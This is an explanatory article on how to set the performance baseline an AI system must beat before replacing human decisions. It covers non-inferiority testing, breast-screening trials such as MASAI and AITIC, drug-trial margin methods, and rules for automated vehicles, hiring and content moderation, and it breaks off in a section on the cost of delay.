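# Choosing the performance baseline an AI system must beat before it replaces human judgment

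## What a performance baseline is and who has to choose one

A performance baseline is the level of performance an AI system must reach before it takes over decisions from people. Hospitals need one for software that reads scans, governments for self-driving cars, employers for programs that rank job applicants, and online platforms for systems that remove posts. In each field, somebody has to decide how well the AI must do and whom to compare it with. Two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether the AI passed if they use different baselines.

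A hypothetical clinic takes 10,000 scans in a year, and 100 of them show a disease. Its doctors read the scans, one doctor per scan. The clinic also runs an AI system on the same scans, without showing the doctors its answers, and counts the mistakes made by the doctors and by the system.

| | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased scans found, of 100 | 85 | 80 |
| Diseased scans missed | 15 | 20 |
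| False alarms, among 9,900 healthy scans | 495 | 198 |
| All errors, among 10,000 scans | 510 | 218 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader finds, which is 85% for the doctors and 80% for the AI. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears, which is 95% for the doctors and 98% for the AI. The error rate is the share of all cases that a reader gets wrong, which is 5.1% for the doctors and 2.2% for the AI. So the AI makes fewer than half as many errors as the doctors but misses five more sick people. The error rate alone can mislead when a disease is rare. A program that called every scan healthy would make only 100 errors here, a rate of 1%, but would find nobody who was sick. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests,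 recommends giving sensitivity and specificity together because each carries information that the other lacks.

These percentages are estimates, and another 100 diseased patients would have produced a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for this, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. The interval for the AI's sensitivity runs from 71% to 87%. The interval for its specificity is much narrower, from 97.7% to 98.3%, because the clinic has 9,900 healthy scans and only 100 diseased ones. In the FDA's worked example, a test that finds 44 of 51 diseased subjects has a sensitivity of 86.3%, with a similarly wide interval of 74.3% to 93.2% that scanning more healthy people would not narrow.

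In a statistical test, the null hypothesis is the claim we assume is true unless the data would be very unlikely under it. Often the claim is that two readers perform equally. Of the clinic's 100 diseased scans, the doctors and the AI both found 72, the doctors alone found 13, the AI alone found 8, and both missed 7. The AI's sensitivity was therefore five percentage points lower than the doctors', with a confidence interval from about 14 points lower to 4 points higher. Because that interval includes zero, the clinic cannot reject the hypothesis of equal sensitivity. It has not shown equality either, since the data also fit a 14-point shortfall.

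### The five parts of a baseline

Every baseline has five parts, and someone has to choose each one. The comparator is the people, team, procedure or fixed standard the AI is compared with. The outcome measure is the quantity compared, such as cancers missed. The margin, set in advance, is either the largest shortfall the chooser will tolerate or the smallest lead the chooser will require. The population is the set of cases used for the comparison. The strength of proof is how sure the chooser wants to be that the AI has met the margin.

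Suppose the clinic's director starts by requiring the AI to find at least as many diseased scans as the clinic's own doctors, across all patients and judged by raw counts. The AI found 80 and the doctors found 85, so it fails. The director could have set each part of that rule differently.

If the director counts all errors instead of missed disease, the AI passes easily, with 218 errors against the doctors' 510. Counting this way treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, perhaps without the director noticing. Compared with the doctors, the AI misses five more patients with the disease and raises 297 fewer false alarms, or about 59 fewer for each extra miss. The director should therefore keep the doctors only if they think a missed disease is more than about 59 times as bad as a false alarm.

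The comparator matters as much. At night the clinic relies on general doctors with no special training in scans, who would find 74 of the 100, and the AI passes against them. If the comparator were two specialists who both read every scan, with an alarm from either one being enough, they would find 92, and the AI would fail by a wide margin.

The director could still compare the AI with the daytime doctors on sensitivity but accept a shortfall of up to 10 points because the AI raises far fewer false alarms. The AI is five points behind, so it would pass. It would fail if the director required a 10-point lead.

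Testing on a different population can reverse the result even if the AI stays the same. Suppose 60 of the diseased scans came from the clinic's new scanner, where the AI found 53 and the doctors 52, and 40 came from an old one, where the AI found 27 and the doctors 33. If the AI were used only on scans from the new machine, it would pass the director's original rule. The error rate also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the AI and the doctors each read 10,000 scans at a specialist hospital where half show disease, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before. The AI now makes 1,100 errors and the doctors 1,000, whereas before the doctors made more than twice as many errors as the AI. In practice sensitivity and specificity would probably change too, because a specialist hospital sees different patients. The FDA warns against testing only on the very healthy and the very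 ill, since leaving out the difficult cases in between overstates how well a device will perform.

The last choice is how strong the proof must be. With a tolerance of 10 points, the AI passed on the raw counts. It fails if the director requires the whole confidence interval to lie within the tolerance, because the interval extends to a shortfall of 14 points. The null hypothesis also changes, and is now that the AI is worse than the comparator by 10 points or more. A test of this hypothesis is called a non-inferiority test, and the AI passes only if the data are strong enough to reject it.

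This example assumes that the clinic knows which 100 scans show disease. It has to learn this from something other than the two readers, perhaps a biopsy or several years of following the patients. This record of right answers is generally called ground truth. The FDA's term is the reference standard, meaning the best available method of establishing whether the condition is present. Scoring the AI against the doctors' own readings would have measured only agreement, and as the FDA puts it, "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." The doctors would automatically have had a perfect score, and the eight diseased scans that only the AI caught would have counted as its mistakes.

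### Degrees of replacement

An AI system can take over a larger or smaller part of a decision, and the baseline has to fit its role. This matters because, in the clinic's figures, the same software gives a different result in each arrangement.

In the mildest case, the AI is an adviser. A doctor reads every scan, sees the AI's opinion and decides. The right comparison is then between doctors with the AI and doctors without it. That comparison can't be made from the clinic's table, because doctors might accept the AI's errors or ignore it when it is right.

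The AI can also sort cases, determining which ones a person sees or how soon. If the clinic's doctors read only the 278 scans that the AI flags, and judge them as they did before, they will find 72 diseased patients. That is fewer than the doctors or the AI would find alone, because both must now catch a diseased scan. Using the AI only to reorder the queue is safer, since a doctor still reads everything and a sorting mistake causes delay. The US rule for such software, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, therefore requires evidence of triage effectiveness, such as a shorter time to review, as well as accuracy. It also requires confidence intervals and separate analyses by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

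Some clinics have two doctors read each scan, and the AI can replace one of them. If an alarm from either reader is enough to flag a scan, one doctor and the AI together find 93 of the 100 cases, while two doctors find 92. The AI alone performs worse than a single doctor, but it is useful as a second reader because it catches eight cases that the doctor misses. The pair also raises every false alarm that either would raise alone.

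Finally, the AI can decide alone. It finds 80, and nobody looks at the 20 it misses.

Official labels do not match these roles exactly. *CPT Appendix S*, the part of the American Medical Association's billing codes that classifies medical software, has three categories, which the panel in charge of the codes clarified in May 2026. Assistive software supplies data that a doctor must interpret. Augmentative software produces a score or other new measure but no independent conclusion. Autonomous software produces its own interpretation and has three levels. At Level I a doctor must accept or reject the recommendation; at Level II the doctor gets a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens; at Level III the software starts the action and continues unless a doctor steps in. "Autonomous" therefore includes software that cannot act without a doctor's consent, and a buyer who takes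 the word to mean "replaces the doctor" would choose the wrong baseline for it.

### Who chooses

In medicine, the people who design a trial propose most of the baseline, and a regulator accepts or refuses it. The European Union's medicines regulator, the EMA, recommends fixing the non-inferiority margin in the protocol, the plan written before the trial begins. Designers must justify the margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and the EMA holds that no single rule covers every clinical situation. In the United States, the FDA advises companies to consult it about the reference standard before they plan a study, but this guidance is not binding.

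Driving is the field where a legislature has come closest to setting the baseline itself. In Great Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State to prepare a statement of safety principles after consulting industry, road users and road safety groups, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer than they would be without such vehicles. A fleet could in theory meet one of these standards and not the other. This part of the Act is not yet in force.

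In June 2026 the government proposed that automated vehicles match the careful and competent driver, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on the draft statement. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier put forward two other baselines, a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault and the average human driver, whom the vehicle would have to beat overall. A draft United Nations regulation also uses the careful and competent driver, and the government gave alignment with it as one reason for not setting a higher standard. The consultation, which proposed ten draft principles according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, closed on 9 September 2026.

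Employers choose their own hiring tools, and agencies and courts decide afterwards whether the choice was lawful. For US employers, the main text has been the 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, keeps among its regulations. The guidelines are based on comparisons between groups of applicants, and they do not require an employer to show that software does better than the recruiter it replaces. If one race, sex or ethnic group passes a selection procedure at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, agencies generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. The employer must then validate the procedure, typically by showing that it relates to performance on the job. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with the smaller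 adverse impact.

That framework may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional, and that an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. National Law Review reported that the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The law firm Constangy argues in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) that even without the guidelines, employers could still be liable for policies that look neutral but fall harder on one group. Courts would then have less written guidance for deciding what counts as a good enough reason for such a policy.

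Platforms mostly choose their own baselines. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explains in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only once it consistently outperforms current enforcement methods. Those methods may be much easier to beat than the most experienced reviewers. Meta also requires each model to meet accuracy benchmarks, but it does not publish the thresholds in that document.

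### Four positions

There are four main positions on where to set a baseline. The first, parity, is that AI may replace people once it performs as well as they do on average, or falls short by no more than a small margin fixed in advance. The second is that AI must first outperform people by a clear margin. The third is that no subgroup of the people affected may end up with worse decisions than it had before, whatever happens to the average. The fourth is that AI must meet a fixed standard based on what the task requires, not on how well people do it now.

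Whether the clinic's AI is approved depends on the baseline. Someone who supports parity, tolerates a 10-point shortfall in sensitivity and accepts the raw counts would approve it. Someone who demands a clear lead in sensitivity would reject it. Someone worried about subgroups would ask about patients examined on the old scanner, where the AI found 27 diseased scans and the doctors found 33. Neither the AI nor the daytime doctors would meet a fixed standard of 90% sensitivity.

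## How a non-inferiority test decides whether AI is close enough

The clinic in the example could not reject the hypothesis that its AI and its doctors were equally sensitive. A study with too few cases can fail to find a real difference, though people often read such a result as proof of equality. Suppose the clinic had tested its doctors on 20 diseased scans and the AI on 20 others, and the doctors had found 17 (85%) and the AI 14 (70%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 40 percentage points worse for the AI to about 10 points better, so a standard test finds no significant difference.

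A hospital that bought any AI "not significantly different" from its doctors would therefore favour sellers with small studies. With 2,000 diseased scans in each group and the same percentages, the difference would be statistically significant and the AI would fail.

A large sample does not always produce a narrow interval. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million scans and reported no significant change in recalls, the cases in which radiologists call a woman back for more tests. The ratio of recalls with AI to recalls without it was 1.00, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.15. Results varied so much between studies that the interval still included a 15% increase.

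### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the AI is unacceptably worse, and the data have to overturn it. Let C be the comparator's true success rate, A the AI's, and M the margin. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), written for drug makers, gives the hypotheses in this form:

- Null hypothesis: C − A ≥ M. The AI is worse than the comparator by M or more.
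- Alternative hypothesis: C − A < M. The AI is worse by less than M, or is not worse at all.

The AI passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for C − A is below M. For a harm expressed as a ratio, such as the AI's rate of missed cancers divided by the doctors' rate, a 20% margin means the upper end must be below 1.20. A small study makes the AI less likely to pass, because a wide interval is likely to cross the margin. An AI whose true shortfall exactly equals the margin still has about a 2.5% chance of passing, because a 95% interval falls entirely below the true value about 2.5% of the time.

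Here are some results the clinic could get with a margin of 10 points.

| 95% interval for the AI's sensitivity, compared with the doctors' | Non-inferior? | Superior? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points worse to 4 better (the clinic's result) | Not shown | Not shown |
| 5 worse to 3 better | Yes | Not shown |
| 7 worse to 2 worse | Yes | No |
| 1 better to 6 better | Yes | Yes |
| 19 worse to 11 worse | No | No |

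In the third row, the AI is clearly worse than the doctors but still passes, because the margin allows a limited shortfall. The FDA includes a similar case among its examples and warns that a successful non-inferiority trial will rarely justify calling two treatments equivalent.

The interval in the fourth row establishes both non-inferiority and superiority. If a trial has one main outcome, the FDA generally lets it test for non-inferiority and then for superiority without a statistical penalty. A false claim of either kind would require the interval to miss the true value on the same side, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. Testing for non-inferiority after failing to show superiority is much harder to justify, because designers who choose a margin at that point already know the results.

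### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, applied this rule to real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening, and the analysis excluded 19 of them.

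In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI arm, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists saw the scores and, for the riskier scans, marks on suspicious areas. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which arm's scans to read. Since a radiologist read every scan, MASAI compared two ways of using radiologists and did not test AI working alone.

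The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Their rate is also a more reliable measure than the number of cancers detected, which can rise because screening picks up tumours that would never have caused harm.

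The AI arm had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard arm had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed the non-inferiority test because the upper end of that confidence interval was below 1.20, the limit set by the 20% margin.

Anyone can check the interval from the case counts. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives 53,043 women in the AI arm and 52,872 in the standard arm, which implies about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Statisticians calculate the interval on the logarithm of the ratio, where chance variation is roughly symmetrical, and then convert back:

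- Ratio: (82 ÷ 53,043) ÷ (93 ÷ 52,872) = 0.879, whose natural logarithm is −0.129.
- Standard error of the logarithm: √(1/82 − 1/53,043 + 1/93 − 1/52,872) = 0.151.
- Limits: −0.129 ± 1.96 × 0.151, which gives −0.426 and 0.168.
- Converted back to ratios: 0.65 and 1.18.

The two terms containing the numbers of women barely affect the answer, so precision depends almost entirely on the 175 cancers. This is why a trial of more than 100,000 women produced such a wide interval.

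The AI passed narrowly. It would have failed with a 15% margin, because the upper limit of 1.18 is above 1.15. By the same calculation, 84 interval cancers in the AI arm instead of 82 would have raised the upper limit to 1.21, and the AI would have failed with a 20% margin too. If both arms had had 93 cases, the interval would have run from about 0.75 to 1.33, so an AI procedure exactly as good as two radiologists would have had less than one chance in four of passing this trial. Lång and colleagues expected a trial of 100,000 women to have at least an 80% chance of success. At the rates that occurred, an 80% chance would require the AI procedure to reduce interval cancers by about a quarter.

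MASAI did not show that the AI procedure reduces interval cancers. *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) reports a 12% reduction, which is the best single estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5% versus 73.8%), while specificity was 98.5% in both arms. The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI arm and 262 in the other, a difference of about 76, yet the AI arm had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never.

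An 18% excess would mean 2.08 interval cancers per 1,000 women instead of 1.76, or about 32 more per 100,000 women screened. Some interval cancers grow between screenings, so radiologists do not overlook all of them. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which about 20–30% had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous scan. But random assignment gives both arms the same risk of new tumours, so a real excess in one arm would have to come from how the scans were read.

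The designers chose 20% by weighing interval cancers against the radiologists' workload. The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), first posted three days before enrolment began, gives the same reason. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI procedure cut readings by 44.3%, or about 92,000 per 100,000 women. A 20% excess would be about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The designers were therefore willing to accept at most one more interval cancer for about every 2,600 readings saved.

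### When one outcome passes and another fails

The Spanish AITIC trial went further and let the software clear scans as normal without a radiologist. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, put the scans of 31,301 women through two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, the AI cleared the scans it scored as low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

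The AI procedure reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It raised the number of cancers found by 15.2% (interval 6.6% to 24.4%), from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But it also raised recalls by 14.8% (interval 9.0% to 20.6%), so it failed the non-inferiority test for recalls.

The abstract does not state the margins, but detection would pass at any margin because the whole interval shows an improvement. Recalls would fail even at a margin of 20%, because the increase could be as large as 20.6%. Allegretto wrote in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate achieved non-inferiority, but the trial's abstract reports the opposite.

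Whether the AI procedure succeeded overall depends on how the trial's designers planned to combine the outcomes. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, they hoped to cut the workload by more than half while keeping detection and recall non-inferior. The AI procedure did not meet that standard.

Requiring an AI system to pass on every outcome does not raise the chance of approving a bad system, but it makes a good one more likely to fail. If a good system has a 90% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has only an 81% chance of passing both. If passing either test were enough, the chance of a false approval could rise from 2.5% to about 5%. The FDA therefore wants designers who test several outcomes to plan the order of the tests and any correction for multiple tests in advance.

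A screening programme might still reasonably adopt the AI procedure. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. The AI procedure recalled about seven more women per 1,000 and found one more cancer. Standard reading recalled 48 women per 1,000 and found 6.3 cancers, nearly the same yield. A programme that considers its current false alarms worthwhile has little reason to refuse more at the same rate per cancer found, unless it lacks the staff for follow-up tests.

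The additional cancers may be less important to find than the average one, though. ScreenPoint Medical reports 10.1% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and might never spread. AITIC also cannot compare interval cancers as MASAI did, because each woman went through both procedures and a cancer that only one of them found would not become an interval cancer.

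AITIC's increase in recalls came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. Among women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional scan, both detection and recalls stayed about the same. Some other ways of using AI have not increased recalls either. AI triage cut recalls by 11% in the studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, although most of these were simulations on past scans. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women. Detection was 17.6% higher with AI, and recalls were 2.5% lower and non-inferior. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the women screened with and without it may have differed in other ways.

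### Where margins come from

Drug regulators begin with what the standard treatment is known to achieve. Under ICH E10, an international drug guideline that the FDA cites, a placebo group is generally inappropriate when an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible harm. Researchers then have to compare the new drug with the existing one and infer whether the new drug would have beaten a placebo.

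Drug trial designers set the non-inferiority margin in two steps, which the FDA, citing the ICH E9 guideline, calls the fixed-margin method. They first estimate the standard drug's effect from past placebo-controlled trials, usually taking the cautious end of the confidence interval. This estimate, M1, is the largest margin they could use, because a new drug that was worse than the standard drug by all of M1 might be no better than a placebo. They then decide how much of that effect patients could acceptably lose, which gives a smaller margin called M2.

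The FDA's example is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Past trials showed it reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1 points. Doctors decided that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial of a newer drug, reteplase, ruled out a loss that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

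The drug regulators' method can be applied roughly to MASAI, and by that method the trial's 20% margin was generous. Every scan in the AI arm still had at least one reader, so the benefit at risk was the second radiologist's contribution. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Keeping half of that benefit would allow a loss of 0.22 per 1,000, whereas MASAI's margin allowed about 0.35. The ASCO Post gives the interval for the absolute difference as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000, so the AI procedure would have failed with a margin of 0.22. The comparison is imperfect because not every cancer that a second reader finds would otherwise have become an interval cancer, but accounting for this would reduce the second reader's effect on interval cancers and make the margin even stricter.

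Regulators disagree about what can justify a larger margin. The FDA allows one if the new drug has another important advantage, such as fewer side effects. It also acknowledges that designers often settle on keeping half the effect partly because keeping more would require impractically large trials. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which was open for comment until May 2026, designers may not widen the margin because of advantages they expect the drug to have. They should prove those advantages separately, and regulators can then weigh them against any loss. If no trial of a practical size can rule out an important loss, the agency wants designers to admit this rather than choose a margin they can meet.

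The workload argument for MASAI's margin fits the American approach better than the European one. Neither document governs screening software, but both bear on whether savings for a health service can justify more risk for patients. The trial measured a real reduction in workload, which matters because many countries are short of breast radiologists. But a woman whose cancer is missed may gain nothing from it. The European method would make this clearer by reporting missed cancers and saved time separately.

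Even with calculations based on past trials, someone must judge how much loss is tolerable. The FDA expects stricter margins when failure is irreversible. The European Medicines Agency points out that when a treatment works very well, losing much of its effect may be unacceptable even if what remains is better than nothing. It recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, particularly where evidence is scarce.

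A margin can also come from the differences among human experts. Suppose five of the clinic's doctors each read 100 diseased scans and detect the disease in 80 to 90 of them, with an average of 85. The director might let the AI fall five percentage points below that average, which is the gap between the average doctor and the weakest, because patients already accept the chance of getting the weakest doctor.

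But some of that spread is luck, so the director would have to subtract the chance variation before using the rest as a margin. If five equally skilled doctors each found 85% in the long run and each read a different set of 100 scans, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about eight points. Basing the margin on disagreement also rewards poor training, because badly trained doctors are likely to disagree more, which loosens the margin. And if an AI only as good as the weakest doctor replaces all five, every patient's scan is read at that doctor's level of accuracy.

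Where expert opinion is the only ground truth, the spread among experts matters even more. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, studied software that detects seizures in newborns from recordings of brain activity. One common test measures how well several experts agree, replaces one expert with the AI, and measures the agreement again. In its original version, the AI passes if the confidence interval for the change in agreement includes zero. This is the same mistake as treating "no significant difference" as equality, since a study with fewer babies has a wider interval, which makes the test easier to pass.

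Kljajic and colleagues found no accepted standard for such tests. They compared several using simulated experts whose accuracy they controlled. The most reliable used Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much several raters agree beyond chance. But a better measure of agreement can't by itself fix a rule that is easier to pass when intervals are wide. Researchers could fix that by deciding in advance the largest drop in agreement they will accept, perhaps based on how much agreement changes when one expert replaces another, and requiring the whole interval to stay within that limit.

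### Absolute and relative margins

A margin can be absolute, such as five percentage points, or relative, such as 20%. Of 100 diseased scans, the clinic's doctors found 85 and the AI found 80, an absolute shortfall of five percentage points. The AI found 6% fewer diseased scans than the doctors but missed 33% more, 20 instead of 15. On the raw counts, the AI would pass with a 20% relative margin if the director applied it to scans found, but fail if she applied it to scans missed.

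Absolute and relative margins also behave differently when the underlying rate changes. MASAI's 20% margin allowed about 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. In a programme with half as many interval cancers, an absolute margin of 0.35 would allow a 40% increase, whereas a 20% margin would allow only 0.18 more per 1,000. Where interval cancers are more common than in MASAI, the relative margin would allow more additional cancers than the absolute one.

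The FDA faced this problem with heart attack drugs. Death rates in the placebo groups had been falling, so an absolute margin based on old trials would have become too loose. The FDA therefore used a relative margin for tenecteplase. The comparator, alteplase, cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 of the placebo risk. Keeping half of that benefit meant a risk of no more than 0.89 of the placebo risk, so tenecteplase's risk could be at most 0.89 ÷ 0.78, or 1.14 times alteplase's. The trial's upper confidence limit for this ratio was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

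### Why careless trials favour the AI

Sloppy work in a trial usually makes the groups look more alike, which hurts a new product in a superiority trial but helps it in a non-inferiority trial. Suppose doctors find 90% of diseased scans and the AI finds 82%, with a margin of five points. The AI should fail. But if the usual doctors read half of the scans in the AI arm, that arm will find 86%. The gap shrinks to four points, and the AI will pass if the trial is large enough.

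Researchers usually analyse people in the group to which they were assigned, whatever happened to them. This is cautious in a superiority trial, but the FDA warns that it can produce a false pass in a non-inferiority trial. MASAI used this approach, and radiologists read scans in the AI arm the standard way when the AI could not process them. That would have made the arms slightly more alike, although it matters little if such scans were rare. The trial prevented worse mixing by never running the AI on scans in the standard arm.

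The comparator also has to perform as well as it normally does. The European Medicines Agency expects trial designers to check this by comparing the comparator's results with those of earlier trials. In a test of AI, this would mean checking that the doctors in the trial did about as well as they do in ordinary work, since an AI can easily match doctors who are tired or reading unfamiliar scans.

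### How many cases a trial needs

Designers choose a sample size that gives an acceptable AI a good chance of passing. With two separate groups of cases, the number needed in each is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [C(1 − C) + A(1 − A)] ÷ (M − (C − A))²

Here C and A are the true success rates of the comparator and the AI, and M is the margin. z₁ is 1.96 for a 2.5% chance of passing an AI that falls short of the comparator by exactly the margin. z₂ is 1.28 for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance that an AI with the assumed success rate will pass.

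If the AI and the human judges both succeed 90% of the time and the margin is five percentage points, the formula gives 10.51 × 0.18 ÷ 0.0025, or about 757 cases per group, though this number is sensitive to the assumptions.

| AI's true rate, with the comparator at 90% | Margin | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 points | 757 |
| 90% | 2.5 points | 3,027 |
| 92% | 5 points | 351 |
| 89% | 5 points | 1,234 |

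Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases the test requires. The test requires far fewer cases if the AI is slightly better than the comparator, and many more if it is one point worse.

If the success rate is sensitivity, all 757 cases in each group must have the disease. MASAI's standard arm had about 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, counting those found at screening and those that appeared later. At that rate, each group would need about 113,000 women, more than twice the size of MASAI's groups.

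A trial needs far fewer scans if the AI and the doctors read the same ones, as in AITIC. If their errors are independent, about 757 diseased scans are enough in total, because both read each one. If they tend to make the same mistakes and disagree on only 10% of the scans, about 421 are enough. These figures are for a single overall verdict. A separate verdict for each group of patients would need about as many diseased scans from every group.

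## The view that matching people is enough

A non-inferiority test can show that an AI is about as good as the people who now make a decision. Supporters of parity think that is reason enough to hand the decision over. They argue that if the AI does no more harm than people do, and is caper, faster or available where people are not, then refusing it makes patients wait or leaves them with no service. They therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants people to keep making the decision.

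The argument can be written as an inequality. The AI should replace people if

h × N < G

where h is the extra harm the AI does per decision, N is the number of decisions, and G is the value of the time, money and access gained, in the same unit as the harm. If the AI does no more harm than people, h is zero or negative and any gain is enough. If it is slightly worse but within a non-inferiority margin, the gain has to outweigh the extra harm.

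In 10,000 scans, the clinic's AI missed five more diseased patients than the doctors did, so h is 0.0005 missed patients per scan and h × N is five. If a doctor takes six minutes to read a scan and costs $150 an hour, replacing the doctors saves $150,000. The AI also raised 297 fewer false alarms, which saves another $89,100 if follow-up tests cost $300 per false alarm. Ignoring the price of the software, the clinic gains about $239,000, or $48,000 for each extra missed patient. Replacement is worthwhile if missing a patient does less than $48,000 of harm. That may be true of a slow-growing cyst, but probably not of a tumour that shortens the patient's life by a year, since American health economists often value a healthy year at around $100,000.

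### When there are not enough doctors

The medical version of the argument usually rests on staff shortages. Suppose 12,000 people need a scan but the clinic's doctors can read only 10,000, and nobody reads the rest. If 1% of the 12,000 have the disease and the doctors catch 85% of the cases in the scans they read, they find 85 of the 120 cases. An AI that reads every scan and catches 80% of cases finds 96. The AI is less sensitive than the doctors but finds more disease, and it would do so whenever more than 625 people's scans would otherwise go unread.

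But the clinic would do better if the doctors kept reading their 10,000 scans and the AI read only the other 2,000, because together they would find 101. A shortage is a strong reason to use AI on scans nobody would read, but a weaker reason to take scans away from doctors, unless those doctors would do more good elsewhere, for instance by performing biopsies that patients are waiting for. Relieving a shortage also doesn't always mean removing people, since MASAI reduced the workload with a radiologist still on every scan.

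### Formulas against experts

The idea that people should choose the cheaper of two methods that perform equally well is older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting things such as whether a patient would recover or a student would get good grades. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgment, while in the statistical or mechanical method, a formula combines them. In every one of the roughly 20 studies Meehl found, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

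One of these studies, from 1943, compared college counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of an equation that used only aptitude score and high school record. The counsellors also had more test scores, an eight-page form and an interview with each student, but they predicted women's grades only about as well as the equation and men's grades less well. In 1979 another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, argued that a formula doesn't need good weights, and that simply adding up the relevant facts often beats expert judgment.

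*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) extended the count to 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formula was clearly better than the experts in 64 studies, about equal in 64, and clearly worse in eight. Those eight had nothing obvious in common, and the experts' training and experience made little difference to how they compared with the formula. The full version of this analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

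Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count ties in favour of the formula because it usually costs less. This is the simplest form of the parity view, but their definition of a tie was loose. They treated two methods as equal if the gap between them was smaller than the gap between 50% and 60% correct, so a formula could trail the experts by nearly ten points and still tie. A non-inferiority test with a five-point margin would be much stricter. However, the experts in most of the studies had more information than the formula, which makes the ties more impressive.

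The studies are weaker evidence for replacing experts altogether, because they compared ways of combining facts that people had often collected. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, a 30-item scale predicted the outcome correctly for about 81% of patients and psychiatrists for about 45%. These figures average the results Grove and Meehl give for each outcome. But the scale depended on staff, who rated the items from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, and some items took a good deal of interpretation.

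Grove and Meehl also left out comparisons in which the experts could decline to predict hard cases and the formula could not. That was a fair way to compare accuracy, but a hospital can't use the resulting count to decide whether software should handle the easy cases and pass the rest to a doctor. The studies scored predictions, so they also don't show how patients or prisoners fared after an institution handed the decision over to a formula.

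### The argument from delay

In driving, the case for parity is mostly about the harm of waiting. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then the head of the US road safety regulator, asked how many lives would be lost while the country waited for perfect cars. A year later Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, tried to estimate the number.

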